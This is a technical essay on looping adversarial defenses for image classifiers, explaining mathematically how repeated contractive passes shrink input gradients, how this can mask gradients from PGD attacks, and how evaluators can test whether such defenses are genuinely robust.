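# Contractive iterative maps and the shrinking of input gradients in looping adversarial defenses

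## Looping defenses and the input gradient

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately and slightly altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The usual setting is image classification, where a neural network labels a picture. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that recognises a photograph of a panda but mislabels a second photograph that a person cannot tell from the first. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term and showed experimentally that images altered to fool one network often fooled others with different settings or different training data.

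Some adversarial defenses run the image, or a hidden state computed from it, through the same map or similar maps many times before the classifier gives its label. These looping defenses tend to score well against standard attacks, sometimes because the model is robust and sometimes only because the loop has degraded the input gradient that the attack uses.

### What the attacker may do, and how PGD does it

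A claim of robustness needs a stated limit on the attacker. Digital images store each colour value as an integer from 0 to 255, and a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most 8, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. In symbols, the altered image $x'$ must satisfy $\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where $x$ is the original image, $\epsilon$ is the limit, and the norm is the largest change to any value. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) gives 4/255 as the usual limit for ImageNet, a collection of large photographs, and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes.

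Changes of this size are barely visible, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values that can each be changed. If the classifier's loss (the number that training reduces, which is high when the classifier is wrong) has a slope of only 0.01 with respect to each value, moving every value by 0.031 in the harmful direction raises the loss by nearly 1, assuming a straight-line estimate is accurate. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that per-pixel limits match real attackers poorly, but they still use these limits because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under a realistic threat too.

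White-box access means that the attacker has the network's weights and knows exactly how the defense works, but does not know the outcome of any random draws it makes at test time. Carlini and colleagues assume this by default, following the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure when its design is public. For a looping defense, the attacker also has the loop's code and the number of passes, and so can in principle differentiate through the whole defense.

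That derivative is the input gradient, $\nabla_x L$: one number per colour value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, uses it as follows. The attack starts from the original image or a random point within the limit, computes the input gradient there, and moves every colour value by a small fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. If a value has strayed beyond the limit, the attack pulls it back to the edge. Then it repeats. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

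$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big),$$

where $y$ is the true label, $S$ the set of allowed perturbations and $\Pi$ the pulling back. They restart the attack from many random points, since a single run may end on a poor local maximum. A common setting, and the default of Räber and colleagues, is 10 steps of a quarter of the limit each. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after such an attack.

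The function sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, so a gradient a thousand times smaller produces the same PGD step, provided that its signs are correct and none of its entries has become zero. Much of the trouble with looping defenses arises when one of these conditions fails.

### The families of looping defense

Some defenses replace the image with a nearby one that a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images, can output or rates as likely. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) loops through a fixed number of gradient-descent steps to search for the generator output closest to the input, then gives that output to the classifier in place of the image. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) goes through the colour values one at a time and replaces each with the most likely nearby value according to a generative model, so every replacement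 depends on those before it.

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced diffusion purification under the name DiffPure. The method adds random noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by denoising in many small steps. At the 8/255 limit on CIFAR-10, the settings listed in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) come to about 100 denoising steps.

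Neural ordinary differential equations put the loop inside the classifier. A network computes the hidden state's rate of change, and a numerical solver advances the state in small steps. Equilibrium models define the hidden state as a point that another pass through the layer leaves unchanged, and software finds that point by iteration.

### One pass and K passes

Take an image of two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a map that blurs and darkens it:

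$$g(x_1, x_2) = (0.5x_1 + 0.3x_2,\;\; 0.3x_1 + 0.5x_2).$$

The Jacobian of a map is the table of its partial derivatives, with one row per output and one column per input. Here it is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If both pixels brighten by 1, both outputs rise by 0.8. If the first pixel brightens by 1 and the second darkens by 1, the outputs change by 0.2 and −0.2. So the map multiplies changes in overall brightness by 0.8 and changes in contrast by 0.2, and it shrinks every other change by a factor in between. These two factors are the singular values of $J$, the factors by which the map stretches or shrinks lengths along certain perpendicular directions. For an image with $n$ colour values, $J$ has $n$ singular values.

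A contraction is a map that multiplies the distance between any two points by at most a fixed factor below 1. The blur is a contraction with factor 0.8, its largest singular value. The Jacobian of a nonlinear map changes from point to point, and the map contracts on a convex region if the Jacobian's largest singular value stays below some fixed number less than 1 throughout the region.

Now let a defense apply maps $g_1, \dots, g_K$ in turn, with $x_0 = x$ and $x_k = g_k(x_{k-1})$, and let the classifier compute a loss $\ell(x_K)$ from the final state. Writing $J_k$ for the Jacobian of $g_k$ at the state that enters it, the chain rule gives the input gradient as

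$$\nabla_x L = J_1^{\top} J_2^{\top} \cdots J_K^{\top}\, \nabla \ell(x_K).$$

Backpropagation, the standard way to compute the input gradient, starts from the classifier's gradient $\nabla \ell(x_K)$ and multiplies it by the transposed Jacobian $J_k^\top$ of each pass, from last to first. If no $J_k$ has a singular value above $c$, the result is at most $c^K$ times as long as $\nabla \ell(x_K)$. With $c = 0.8$ and 50 passes, that factor is $0.8^{50}$, about 0.000014.

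Looping also changes the gradient's direction. Suppose the classifier after 50 passes of the blur uses only the first pixel, so its own gradient is $(1, 0)$. That vector is the sum of a brightness part, $(0.5, 0.5)$, and a contrast part, $(0.5, -0.5)$. Backpropagation through the loop multiplies the contrast part by $0.2^{50}$, roughly $10^{-35}$, which makes it too small to affect the sum. The attacker receives about $(0.000007, 0.000007)$, equal on both pixels, although the classifier uses only one of them. The gradient is still correct in this linear example, because almost nothing but brightness remains after 50 passes.

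The formula applies when the image enters only once, at the start. In Defense-GAN, the image enters at every descent step, so the gradient is a sum of products of different lengths and can behave quite differently.

### What a small gradient can mean

An input gradient of 0.000014 has two possible explanations. The output may barely depend on the input anywhere within the perturbation limit, in which case the defense's robust accuracy is real. Or adversarial examples may remain within the limit, but the gradient is too small to guide the attack to them.

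A one-dimensional loop shows why the size of the input gradient alone cannot determine whether an input is safe. The input is a number between −1 and 1. Each pass of the loop moves a positive number a fifth of the way towards 1 and a negative number a fifth of the way towards −1, and after 50 passes the classifier outputs the sign. The derivative of the final state is 0.000014 at every input except zero. If an attacker can change the input by at most 0.031, an input of 0.9 is safe, but an input of 0.02 is not, because a change of 0.03 takes it to −0.01 and the loop then moves it close to −1. Both inputs have the same gradient, and whether each is safe depends only on its distance from zero.

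PGD would break the input at 0.02, since the sign of the derivative is correct. The attack fails when the derivative underflows. At a factor of 0.8, about 390 passes push the product below $10^{-38}$, the edge of the normal range of single-precision numbers, and the attack stops moving on hardware that treats anything smaller as zero. Fewer passes are enough when the classifier is so confident that the loss has flattened out.

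Räber and colleagues tested a defense that passes each ImageNet picture through JPEG compression and decompression 50 times before classifying it. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 69.92%. A PGD attack at 8/255 with the gradient taken through all 50 passes lowered this only to 67.92%, which looks like near-perfect robustness. The researchers then attacked the same 50-pass defense with gradients taken through fewer passes.

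| Passes in the defense | Passes in the attack's gradient | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 67.92% |
| 50 | 10 | 58.76% |
| 50 | 5 | 43.56% |
| 50 | 1 | 7.10% |
| 1 | 1 | 5.50% |

Forty-nine extra passes raised the defense's accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. An attack whose gradient ran through 25 passes lowered the accuracy of a classifier with no JPEG step only from 80.64% to 78.94%, so that gradient was almost useless to an attacker. The experiment does not isolate the effect of shrinkage, because JPEG rounds its numbers, rounding has no useful derivative, and Räber and colleagues differentiate a smooth approximation instead. Errors in that approximation may compound over 50 passes along with any contraction.

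Contraction can also come without this defect, judging by one check. *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* (2025) reports that neural differential equations trained to contract kept 64.9% accuracy on handwritten digits under a white-box PGD attack with a limit of 0.03, and 89.3% on adversarial images transferred from an ordinary model of the same design. The white-box attack, which used the contractive model's own gradient, did far more damage, as expected when that gradient still points in a useful direction. This check does not rule out a stronger attack that uses neither model's gradient.

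### Where the question comes from

Papers on early looping defenses presented the difficulty of differentiating them as a strength. Song and colleagues unrolled PixelDefend into one very deep network and ran an iterative gradient attack on it. The gradients vanished and the attack returned the original images unchanged, as PGD must when every gradient entry is zero. Song and colleagues cited this as part of their evidence that adversarial examples against the combined system are hard to find, and added that the attack took about 10 hours for 100 images. Samangouei and colleagues likewise listed the descent loop among Defense-GAN's advantages, because an attacker would have to apply the chain rule recursively through every step.

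Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) rejected the inference in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They used the existing term gradient masking for a defense that "does not have useful gradients" for generating adversarial examples. As Carlini and colleagues noted a year later, gradient attacks may fail even though the set of adversarial perturbations has not shrunk at all. Some models learn to mask their gradients in training. Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients for masking that the design of the defense makes inevitable, and they distinguish three forms.

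Shattered gradients do not exist or are incorrect, because the defense contains a non-differentiable step or is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time, when the attacker differentiates one random draw and the defense then classifies with another. Vanishing or exploding gradients often come from defenses that evaluate a network repeatedly, feeding each output into the next evaluation. Unrolled, this loop amounts to an extremely deep network. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN belong to this last category, and Athalye and colleagues bypassed both at least in part with methods that avoid the unrolled gradient. Of the nine defenses they examined from a single 2018 conference, seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They also rejected the argument that a defense is more robust because attacking it takes longer, for example ten seconds instead of one.

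The categories overlap. Repeated JPEG has a non-differentiable step inside a loop, and diffusion purification has randomness inside one. The problem continued after 2018. The first evaluation of DiffPure, in 2022, approximated the gradient through the denoising steps to save memory, and *ADBM* (2024) reports that later work found this attack flawed.

An evaluator can test a looping defense in stages. The first is to predict the size of the input gradient from the contraction factor and the number of passes. The second is to check that the software's gradient matches the actual change in the output when the input moves slightly, since an error in the gradient carries into everything computed from it. If they match, the evaluator can measure the singular values of the whole loop at real test images, then use the gradient size and the margin (the score of the true class minus the highest score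 of any other) to estimate the distance to a class change and compare it with 8/255. That estimate is local, as the input at 0.02 showed, so the last stage is to attack the defense with methods that do not rely on the loop's own gradient.

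## How repeated contraction shrinks the gradient

For a loop that reads the image only as its starting state, the bound of $c^K$ on the input gradient follows from one property of singular values: a matrix lengthens no vector by more than its largest singular value, and its transpose has the same singular values. Write $v_K = \nabla \ell(x_K)$ for the classifier's gradient and $v_{k-1} = J_k^\top v_k$ for each step of backpropagation, so that $v_0$ is the input gradient. If no $J_k$ has a singular value above $c$, each step multiplies the length by at most $c$, and so

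$$\|\nabla_x L\|_2 = \|v_0\|_2 \le c\,\|v_1\|_2 \le \dots \le c^K \|\nabla \ell(x_K)\|_2 .$$

The same argument with the smallest singular value $s$ gives a lower bound of $s^K$ times the length of the classifier's gradient. The gradient's direction determines where its length falls between the lower and upper bounds. For an attacker with a per-pixel limit, the relevant quantity is the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, which can be up to $\sqrt{n}$ times its length, or about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image. This factor changes the starting value but not the rate of decay.

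The proof uses the Jacobians only at the states that one image passes through. Under the stronger assumption that every pass contracts by $c$ over a whole convex region and no pass leads out of it, any two images $x$ and $x'$ in the region end up at most $c^K\|x-x'\|$ apart. Only this second result limits what an attacker can do by moving the image a finite distance, because small Jacobians along one path do not constrain a path that starts 0.05 away.

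Contraction over the whole region also makes classes harder to distinguish. Two CIFAR-10 images with values between 0 and 1 are at most 55.4 apart, so 50 passes at $c = 0.8$ bring all possible images within 0.0008 of one another. The classifier would have to separate ten classes using the small differences that remain. A defense that keeps its accuracy over many passes therefore usually contracts only in some directions or in some parts of the region, and its robustness depends on which ones.

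### Uniform shrinking toward a point

Let each pass move the state a fifth of the way toward a fixed point $a$, so that $g(x) = a + 0.8(x-a)$ and $x_K = a + 0.8^K(x-a)$. A linear classifier with two classes then computes the margin $m(z) = w\cdot z + b$ from the final state. As a function of the original image, the margin of the whole defense is

$$M_K(x) = m(a) + 0.8^K\, w\cdot(x-a),$$

and its gradient is $0.8^K w$ everywhere.

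Suppose first that the classifier's boundary passes through $a$, so $m(a) = 0$ and $M_K(x) = 0.8^K m(x)$. The margin keeps its sign, so no label changes. With two pixels, $a = (0.5, 0.5)$, $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = -0.5$, the boundary is the line $x_1 = 0.5$. The input $(0.52, 0.5)$ has a margin of 0.02 and lies 0.02 from the boundary. After 50 passes its margin is 0.00000029 and the gradient has length 0.000014. Both have shrunk by a factor of about 70,000, so their ratio is still 0.02.

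PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so it succeeds on this input in its first step. An attack that moves by 0.1 times the raw gradient would advance by about a millionth per step and appear to fail. The forward computation is also close to the limit of single precision. Near 0.5, single-precision numbers are about 0.00000006 apart, so only about five rounding steps separate the final state from $a$. With many more passes, the label would depend on how the software rounds.

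A classifier trained behind this loop could also undo the shrinking by making its weights 70,000 times larger. This would return the gradient to its original size without moving the decision boundary. Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011) made a related point about learned features in *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, where they noted that a contraction equally strong at all distances would be useless because it would only change the global scale.

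If the classifier's boundary moves slightly, to $x_1 = 0.49$, then $m(a) = 0.01$ and the boundary of the whole defense lies at $x_1 = 0.5 - 0.01/0.8^K$. It starts at 0.49 and reaches 0.41 after 10 passes and 0.06 after 17. From 18 passes on, it lies outside the range of possible pixel values, so every image gets the same label. No attack can change that label, so the defense is robust, but it no longer distinguishes between the classes. Its accuracy on unaltered images is 50% when the two classes are equally common.

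### Projection toward a line

The second map leaves one pixel unchanged and shrinks the other, $g(x_1, x_2) = (x_1,\, 0.8x_2)$, so repeated passes push every point toward the horizontal line $x_2 = 0$. The line represents the set of natural images, and $x_2$ represents a deviation from it. The classifier computes the margin $0.1z_1 + z_2$, so it relies mostly on the direction in which natural images do not vary. After $K$ passes the margin is $0.1x_1 + 0.8^K x_2$ and its gradient is $(0.1,\, 0.8^K)$.

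The input $(1, 0)$ lies on the line and has margin 0.1 for every $K$. Because the whole defense is still linear, the input's exact distance from the boundary is its margin divided by the length of the gradient.

| Passes | Gradient of the margin | Length of gradient | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.1, 1) | 1.005 | 0.0995 |
| 5 | (0.1, 0.328) | 0.343 | 0.292 |
| 10 | (0.1, 0.107) | 0.147 | 0.682 |
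| 20 | (0.1, 0.012) | 0.101 | 0.993 |
| 50 | (0.1, 0.00001) | 0.100 | 1.000 |

These distances are Euclidean. If the change to each pixel is capped instead, the attacker needs a cap of 0.091 without the loop, 0.48 after 10 passes and 1.0 after 50.

The gain is real because the loop moves the points where the label changes, so it doesn't depend on how the attacker searches for them. Without the loop, the smallest change that flips the label moves the input to about $(0.99, -0.099)$. Fifty passes reduce the second coordinate to about −0.000001, and the margin returns to 0.099. With the loop, the attacker has to move the input along the line from $x_1 = 1$ to $x_1 = 0$ to change the label.

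The loop cannot reduce the gradient below 0.1, because that is the classifier's own slope along the line. This also limits the protection. For example, the loop also leaves the input $(0.02, 0)$ unchanged. As the number of passes grows, this input's distance from the boundary rises from 0.002 to at most 0.02, which is its distance along the line. An attacker who can move the input by up to 0.031 can therefore change its classification at any number of passes.

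How much the loop helps depends on the classifier. With weights $(1, 0.1)$ instead, the classifier already relies mostly on $x_1$, so the distance for the input $(1, 0)$ rises only from 0.995 to 1. The general bound would not have predicted these results, because the largest singular value of the map is 1 and so $c^K = 1$ for every $K$. The earlier classifier's gradient fell because most of it lay in the direction that the map shrinks.

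### Two attractors

In both maps so far, the Jacobian is the same at every point. The third loop follows the differential equation $dx/dt = x - x^3$ from time 0 to time 10. The right-hand side is positive between 0 and 1 and negative between −1 and 0, so a positive starting value moves toward the attractor at 1 and a negative one toward the attractor at −1. The classifier outputs the sign of the final state.

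The equation has an exact solution. Substituting $u = x^{-2}$ turns it into the linear equation $du/dt = 2 - 2u$. Solving this and converting back gives

$$x(t) = \frac{x e^{t}}{\sqrt{1 + x^2(e^{2t}-1)}}, \qquad \frac{dx(t)}{dx} = \frac{e^{t}}{\big(1 + x^2(e^{2t}-1)\big)^{3/2}},$$

where $x$ on the right is the starting value. At time 10 the derivative takes the values below. The last column divides the final state by the derivative, which is how far away a straight-line estimate would place the change of label.

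| Starting value | Derivative of final state | True distance to a flip | Straight-line estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22,026 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 2.05 | 0.001 | 0.49 |
| 0.02 | 0.00026 | 0.02 | 3,900 |
| 0.05 | 0.000016 | 0.05 | 61,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.000000016 | 0.5 | 61 million |

At 0.05, the estimate is wrong by a factor of more than a million. The derivative exceeds 1 only within about 0.0013 of zero, and the function makes its whole jump between the two attractors in and around that interval. Everywhere else it is nearly flat, with a value close to 1 or −1.

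The table contains some information about distance, but it is easy to misread. Away from zero, the derivative is close to $e^{-2t}/x^3$, so at a fixed running time, a gradient a thousand times smaller means a distance only ten times larger. Running the loop for one more unit of time divides the gradient by 7.4 without moving the boundary. Comparing gradient sizes between two defenses with different running times is therefore meaningless here.

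Software runs the flow as a loop, for example as 100 steps of 0.1. Under the simplest solver, Euler's method, each pass computes $x + 0.1(x - x^3)$. The derivative of one pass is $1.1 - 0.3x^2$, which is 1.1 at zero, 0.8 at the attractors, and below 1 only where $|x|$ exceeds 0.577. A state that starts at 0.05 takes 28 passes to get beyond that point, and those passes stretch small changes by a factor of about 8. The remaining 72 passes shrink them, and the derivative of the whole loop is about 0.000005. At zero, all 100 passes stretch small changes, and the derivative is $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800. These figures differ from the exact 0.000016 and 22,026 because Euler's method is inaccurate at this step size, but the boundary is at zero either way.

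The loop contracts near each attractor and expands between them. An evaluator who measured Jacobians only along the path of a correctly classified image would see their product shrink toward zero and could miss the expansion between attractors.

Attractors can also move the decision boundary. If the classifier's threshold is 0.3 instead of zero, then after time 10 only starting values below about 0.00001 end up under it. The boundary is now in effect the edge between the two basins, the sets of starting points that lead to each attractor. A positive-class image at 0.35 becomes much harder to flip, because its distance to the boundary grows from 0.05 to 0.35, but a negative-class image at 0.2 now gets the wrong label. Whether this change helps depends on how well the basins match the true classes.

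### Projection onto a manifold of images

Real purification defenses are meant to behave something like the second example, but in many dimensions and with a curved surface instead of a line. They are based on the assumption that natural images lie close to a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. At any point on the manifold, the tangent directions lead along it toward other natural images, and the normal directions lead off it.

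The ideal purifier would replace each input with the nearest point $p(x)$ on the manifold $M$. Leobacher and Steinicke (2018), in *Existence, Uniqueness and Regularity of the Projection onto Differentiable Manifolds*, derived the Jacobian of $p$. At a point on the manifold, the Jacobian is $P_T$, the orthogonal projector onto the tangent directions, which keeps the tangent part of a vector and sets the normal part to zero. Its singular values are therefore all 1 or 0. The input gradient of a classifier behind this purifier is the tangent part of the classifier's own gradient, which explains the floor of 0.1 in the second example.

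Away from the manifold a curvature factor enters:

$$Dp(x) = \big(I - \|x - p(x)\|\, L\big)^{-1} P_T ,$$

where $L$, the shape operator, measures how the manifold bends in the direction of $x$. On a circle of radius 1 the formula is easy to check. A point at distance $r$ from the centre projects to the nearest point of the circle, and a small sideways step comes out $1/r$ times as long. Outside the circle the projection shrinks such steps. At $r = 0.1$ it makes them ten times longer, and at the centre no nearest point exists, because all points of the circle are equally close. The centre corresponds to zero in the flow with two attractors. Even a perfect projection thus has places where tiny changes of the input have large effects, and they lie midway between different parts of the manifold. If the manifolds of two classes are separate, some of these places lie between the classes.

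Learned purifiers approximate this behaviour. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, and a denoising autoencoder learns to reconstruct a clean example from a noisy copy. A contractive autoencoder instead has a penalty on the size of its Jacobian. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, showed that the two are nearly equivalent for small noise if the penalty applies to the whole reconstruction. They proved that, as the noise level $\sigma$ goes to zero, the best reconstruction $r$ satisfies

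$$r(x) = x + \sigma^2 \nabla \log p(x) + o(\sigma^2), \qquad \frac{\partial r}{\partial x} = I + \sigma^2\, \nabla^2 \log p(x) + o(\sigma^2),$$

where $p(x)$ is here the probability density of the data. Along the manifold the log-density hardly curves, so the eigenvalues of the Jacobian are near 1. Across it the log-density falls off sharply, and the eigenvalues are below 1.

The factor of 0.8 in the second example can arise when the data scatter around the line with a standard deviation of $2\sigma$, because the optimal denoiser then multiplies a point's deviation from the line by $4\sigma^2/(4\sigma^2+\sigma^2) = 0.8$. The small-noise formula gives 0.75, which is close even though the noise is not really small.

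Rifai and colleagues explained why training produces this pattern. The penalty discourages sensitivity to changes in every direction, but the network still has to reconstruct neighbouring training examples differently, so it stays sensitive in the directions in which they differ. Rifai and colleagues measured the singular values of the Jacobian of the encoder, the compressing half of the network, on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. The contractive autoencoder had fewer large singular values than the alternatives, and its spectrum fell more steeply.

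Repeated passes can shrink the gradient substantially even when each pass scales it by a factor near 1. A factor of 0.99 along the manifold leaves 61% of the tangent gradient after 50 passes, and a factor of 0.95 leaves 8%. A repeated denoiser also drifts toward peaks in the density wherever the density varies along the manifold. In the extreme case that Alain and Bengio describe, a heavily regularised autoencoder trained on three points has a nearly flat reconstruction around each of them. Iterating such a map produces separate attractors, like the flow above. Alain and Bengio also trained denoising autoencoders on points along a two-dimensional spiral. Their figure shows the correction $r(x) - x$ pointing to the nearest arm of the spiral and reversing halfway between two arms. They chose the two most visually appealing of several training runs for the figure, so it illustrates the mechanism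 but does not show how often training produces it.

*Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) gives a similar theoretical result for diffusion models. When an image is scaled by $t$ and noise of size $\sigma$ is added, the Jacobian of the ideal denoiser is of order $1/t$ along the image manifold, which only undoes the scaling. Across the manifold, the Jacobian is smaller by a factor of order $(\sigma/(t\tau))^2$, where $\tau$ is a length that bounds the manifold's curvature. If $\sigma/t$ is a tenth of $\tau$, the response across the manifold is about a hundredth of the response along it.

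Trained networks can differ greatly from these ideals. In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) trained autoencoders to turn adversarial images of handwritten digits back into the originals. The autoencoders corrected at least 90% of the errors, including errors on adversarial images made for other networks. But when the researchers attacked the autoencoder and the classifier together, the average distortion needed fell from between 0.084 and 0.098 for the four classifiers alone to between 0.038 and 0.051 for the combined models, so adding the autoencoder had made the system easier to attack. Gu and Rigazio suggest that the autoencoder had its own blind spots because it was trained without knowledge of the classification task.

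Training the whole classifier with a contractive penalty on every layer instead raised the distortion to between 0.102 and 0.107. The attack still succeeded on every image, so the penalty only pushed the boundary out by 8% to 27%. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) says that many stronger attacks have appeared since that test.

Modern denoisers are not guaranteed to be contractions either. *Provably Contractive and High-Quality Denoisers for Convergent Restoration* (2026) compares two standard denoising networks, DnCNN and Restormer, with one whose design guarantees contraction. Under small perturbations computed from the loss gradient, the output error of the standard networks grew much faster than that of the contractive one. A bound of $c^K$ with $c < 1$ therefore requires evidence that the particular network is contractive, from its design or from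 measured singular values.

### Adversarial examples on the manifold

An exact projection does not move points on the manifold. If the classifier mislabels a natural image within the attacker's limit, that image passes through the loop unchanged for any $K$. The value of projection therefore depends on how far the input is from the nearest such image.

Ordinary attacks seem to push images off the manifold. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) estimates the local manifold around an image of a handwritten character from its 50 nearest neighbours and measures how far adversarial examples lie from it. The distance was about equal to the size of the perturbation, so the attack had moved almost at right angles to the manifold. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) splits PGD perturbations into a part along the manifold and a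 part off it. In its examples, the off-manifold part was almost enough to flip the label by itself, while the other part barely changed the classifier's scores.

In both results, the attack could move in any direction and made the smallest change that worked. In the example of the line, too, the smallest attack on the bare classifier is almost entirely off the line, although moving along the line can also change the label. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) searches along the manifold with two approximate methods and reports higher attack success than for off-manifold examples. Because the methods are approximate, it is not certain that the images stayed on the manifold. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) avoids this uncertainty by using artificial data that lie exactly on a sphere. Its attack takes up to 1,000 gradient steps and returns to the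 sphere after each.

In *Fortified Networks*, Lamb, Binas and colleagues (2018) acknowledge earlier demonstrations of adversarial examples on the manifold but still build a defense on projection. They insert denoising autoencoders between a classifier's layers to pull hidden states back toward those that natural images produce. Against a single-step gradient attack on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.03, a network trained on adversarial examples had 79.34% accuracy. Adding an autoencoder in the hidden layers raised this to 81.80%, while adding it at the input instead raised it to 79.77%. Single-step attacks are weak, so even these small gains are probably optimistic.

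Backpropagation through a good projection keeps the part of the classifier's gradient that is tangent to the manifold and removes the rest. An attacker can use the tangent part to find mistakes on the manifold. The attacker loses it only if the loop also shrinks the tangent directions, for example by a factor of 0.95 on each of many passes, or if the gradient is computed incorrectly.

### Do eigenvalues below 1 force attacks to be larger?

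Researchers have recently argued that filters that dampen deviations from natural images offer a general gain. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) study a defense that adds random noise to an image and then applies a bilateral filter repeatedly, up to 100 times at test time. The bilateral filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, giving more weight to those that are close and similar in colour.

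Their idealised filter $\varphi$ leaves every natural image unchanged, $\varphi(x) = x$, and shrinks every deviation, $\|\varphi(x+\delta) - \varphi(x)\| < \|\delta\|$. A small perturbation $\delta$ then reaches the classifier as approximately $J\delta$, where $J$ is the filter's Jacobian. If $\delta$ fools the classifier alone, the attacker must now submit $J^{-1}\delta$. The argument is that since the eigenvalues of $J$ are below 1, $J^{-1}$ enlarges perturbations, so the new attack must be larger by a factor of at least the inverse of the largest eigenvalue.

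The filter cannot both leave every natural image unchanged and strictly shrink every perturbation. If $\delta$ is a step from one natural image to another, the filter leaves both images unchanged, so $\delta$ keeps its length and the strict inequality fails. The inequality can be strict only for perturbations off the manifold of natural images. Along the manifold the factor is 1, so no shrinking is guaranteed.

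If the loop leaves the image in place and every singular value of $J$ is at most some $s < 1$ throughout the attacker's range, an attack on the filtered classifier must be at least $1/s$ times as large as one on the bare classifier. The uniform shrinking in the first example meets only the second condition, with $s = 0.8^K$. It gives no protection when the boundary passes through $a$, because the loop moves the image toward the boundary as it shrinks the perturbation.

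Stalder and colleagues concede that every practical filter violates the first property, because it changes clean images. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that pixel averaging and JPEG compression change them only slightly, while diffusion purifiers alter them markedly. It also finds that purification seldom restores the original response and more often smooths perturbations into a consistent direction.

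The argument also uses eigenvalues where a statement about lengths requires singular values. An eigenvalue gives the stretch only for vectors that keep their direction. Consider

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues of $J$ are 0.8, yet $J$ sends $(0, 1)$ to $(2, 0.8)$, which has length 2.15. An attacker can therefore deliver $(2, 0.8)$ to the classifier with a perturbation of length 1, although the eigenvalue bound implies a length of at least 2.69. Repeating the pass increases this amplification at first. The upper right entry of $J^K$ is $2K \cdot 0.8^{K-1}$, which reaches 4.1 after four passes, and the loop shrinks every perturbation only from the seventeenth pass on. After 50 passes that entry is 0.0018, which is 125 times as large as $0.8^{50}$.

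If a Jacobian is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, its eigenvalues equal its singular values, so confusing the two does no harm. *Nesterov acceleration in benignly non-convex landscapes* (2024) proves that the exact nearest-point projection has such a Jacobian. The small-noise formula of Alain and Bengio also gives a symmetric Jacobian. A trained network's Jacobian is not guaranteed to be symmetric. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) notes that the Jacobian of a learned score network, the part of a diffusion model that estimates the gradient of the log-density, is not exactly symmetric. Alain and Bengio got their best results from autoencoders whose design does not force symmetry.

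The bilateral filter fails the strict inequality because its weights depend only on pixel positions and colour differences. If the attacker raises every colour value by the same amount, the weights stay the same and the output rises by exactly that amount. The filter therefore transmits a uniform change of brightness in full, however often it runs, so the largest singular value of its Jacobian is at least 1.

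The experiments are consistent with a modest and uneven effect. Stalder and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 with and without the filter. When attacks could change each pixel by at most about 8/255, the filter alone raised accuracy from 0.2% to 1.0%. When attacks were limited by the length of the perturbation instead, it raised accuracy from 1.3% to 11.9%. Under the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack, accuracy went from 0.6% to 0.5%, a difference well within the variation between runs. The gain was bigger on ImageNet10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, where accuracy under attack at a limit of about 4/255 rose from 10.9% to 27.0%.

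Some of the protection may come from gradient masking. Stalder and colleagues suspected this after seeing unusually high accuracy on their larger models at perturbations beyond 8/255, because the filter's advantage was much less pronounced under an attack they had built to get around masking. On ImageNet10, the filtered network had 30.7% accuracy under that attack and the unfiltered one had 16.1%, so masking cannot account for the whole gain there unless the attack itself misses some adversarial examples.

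## Loops that receive the input at every step

Defense-GAN and equilibrium models receive the image at every pass, so the bound of $c^K$ does not apply, and their input gradient generally does not shrink as the number of passes grows. If PGD makes no progress against such a loop, the evaluator should suspect that the computed gradient is wrong before concluding that the defense works.

Write the loop as $z_k = f(z_{k-1}, x)$, where $x$ is the image and $z$ the hidden state. Each pass now has two Jacobians. The state Jacobian $B_k$ gives the response to a change in the incoming state, and the input Jacobian $C_k$ gives the response to a change in the image while the incoming state stays fixed. If $D_k$ is the derivative of $z_k$ with respect to the image, the chain rule gives $D_k = B_k D_{k-1} + C_k$. When the starting state does not depend on the image, $D_0 = 0$ and the recursion expands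 to

$$D_K = C_K + B_K C_{K-1} + B_K B_{K-1} C_{K-2} + \dots + B_K \cdots B_2\, C_1 .$$

Contraction shrinks the contributions of early passes, but the last pass contributes $C_K$ at full size.

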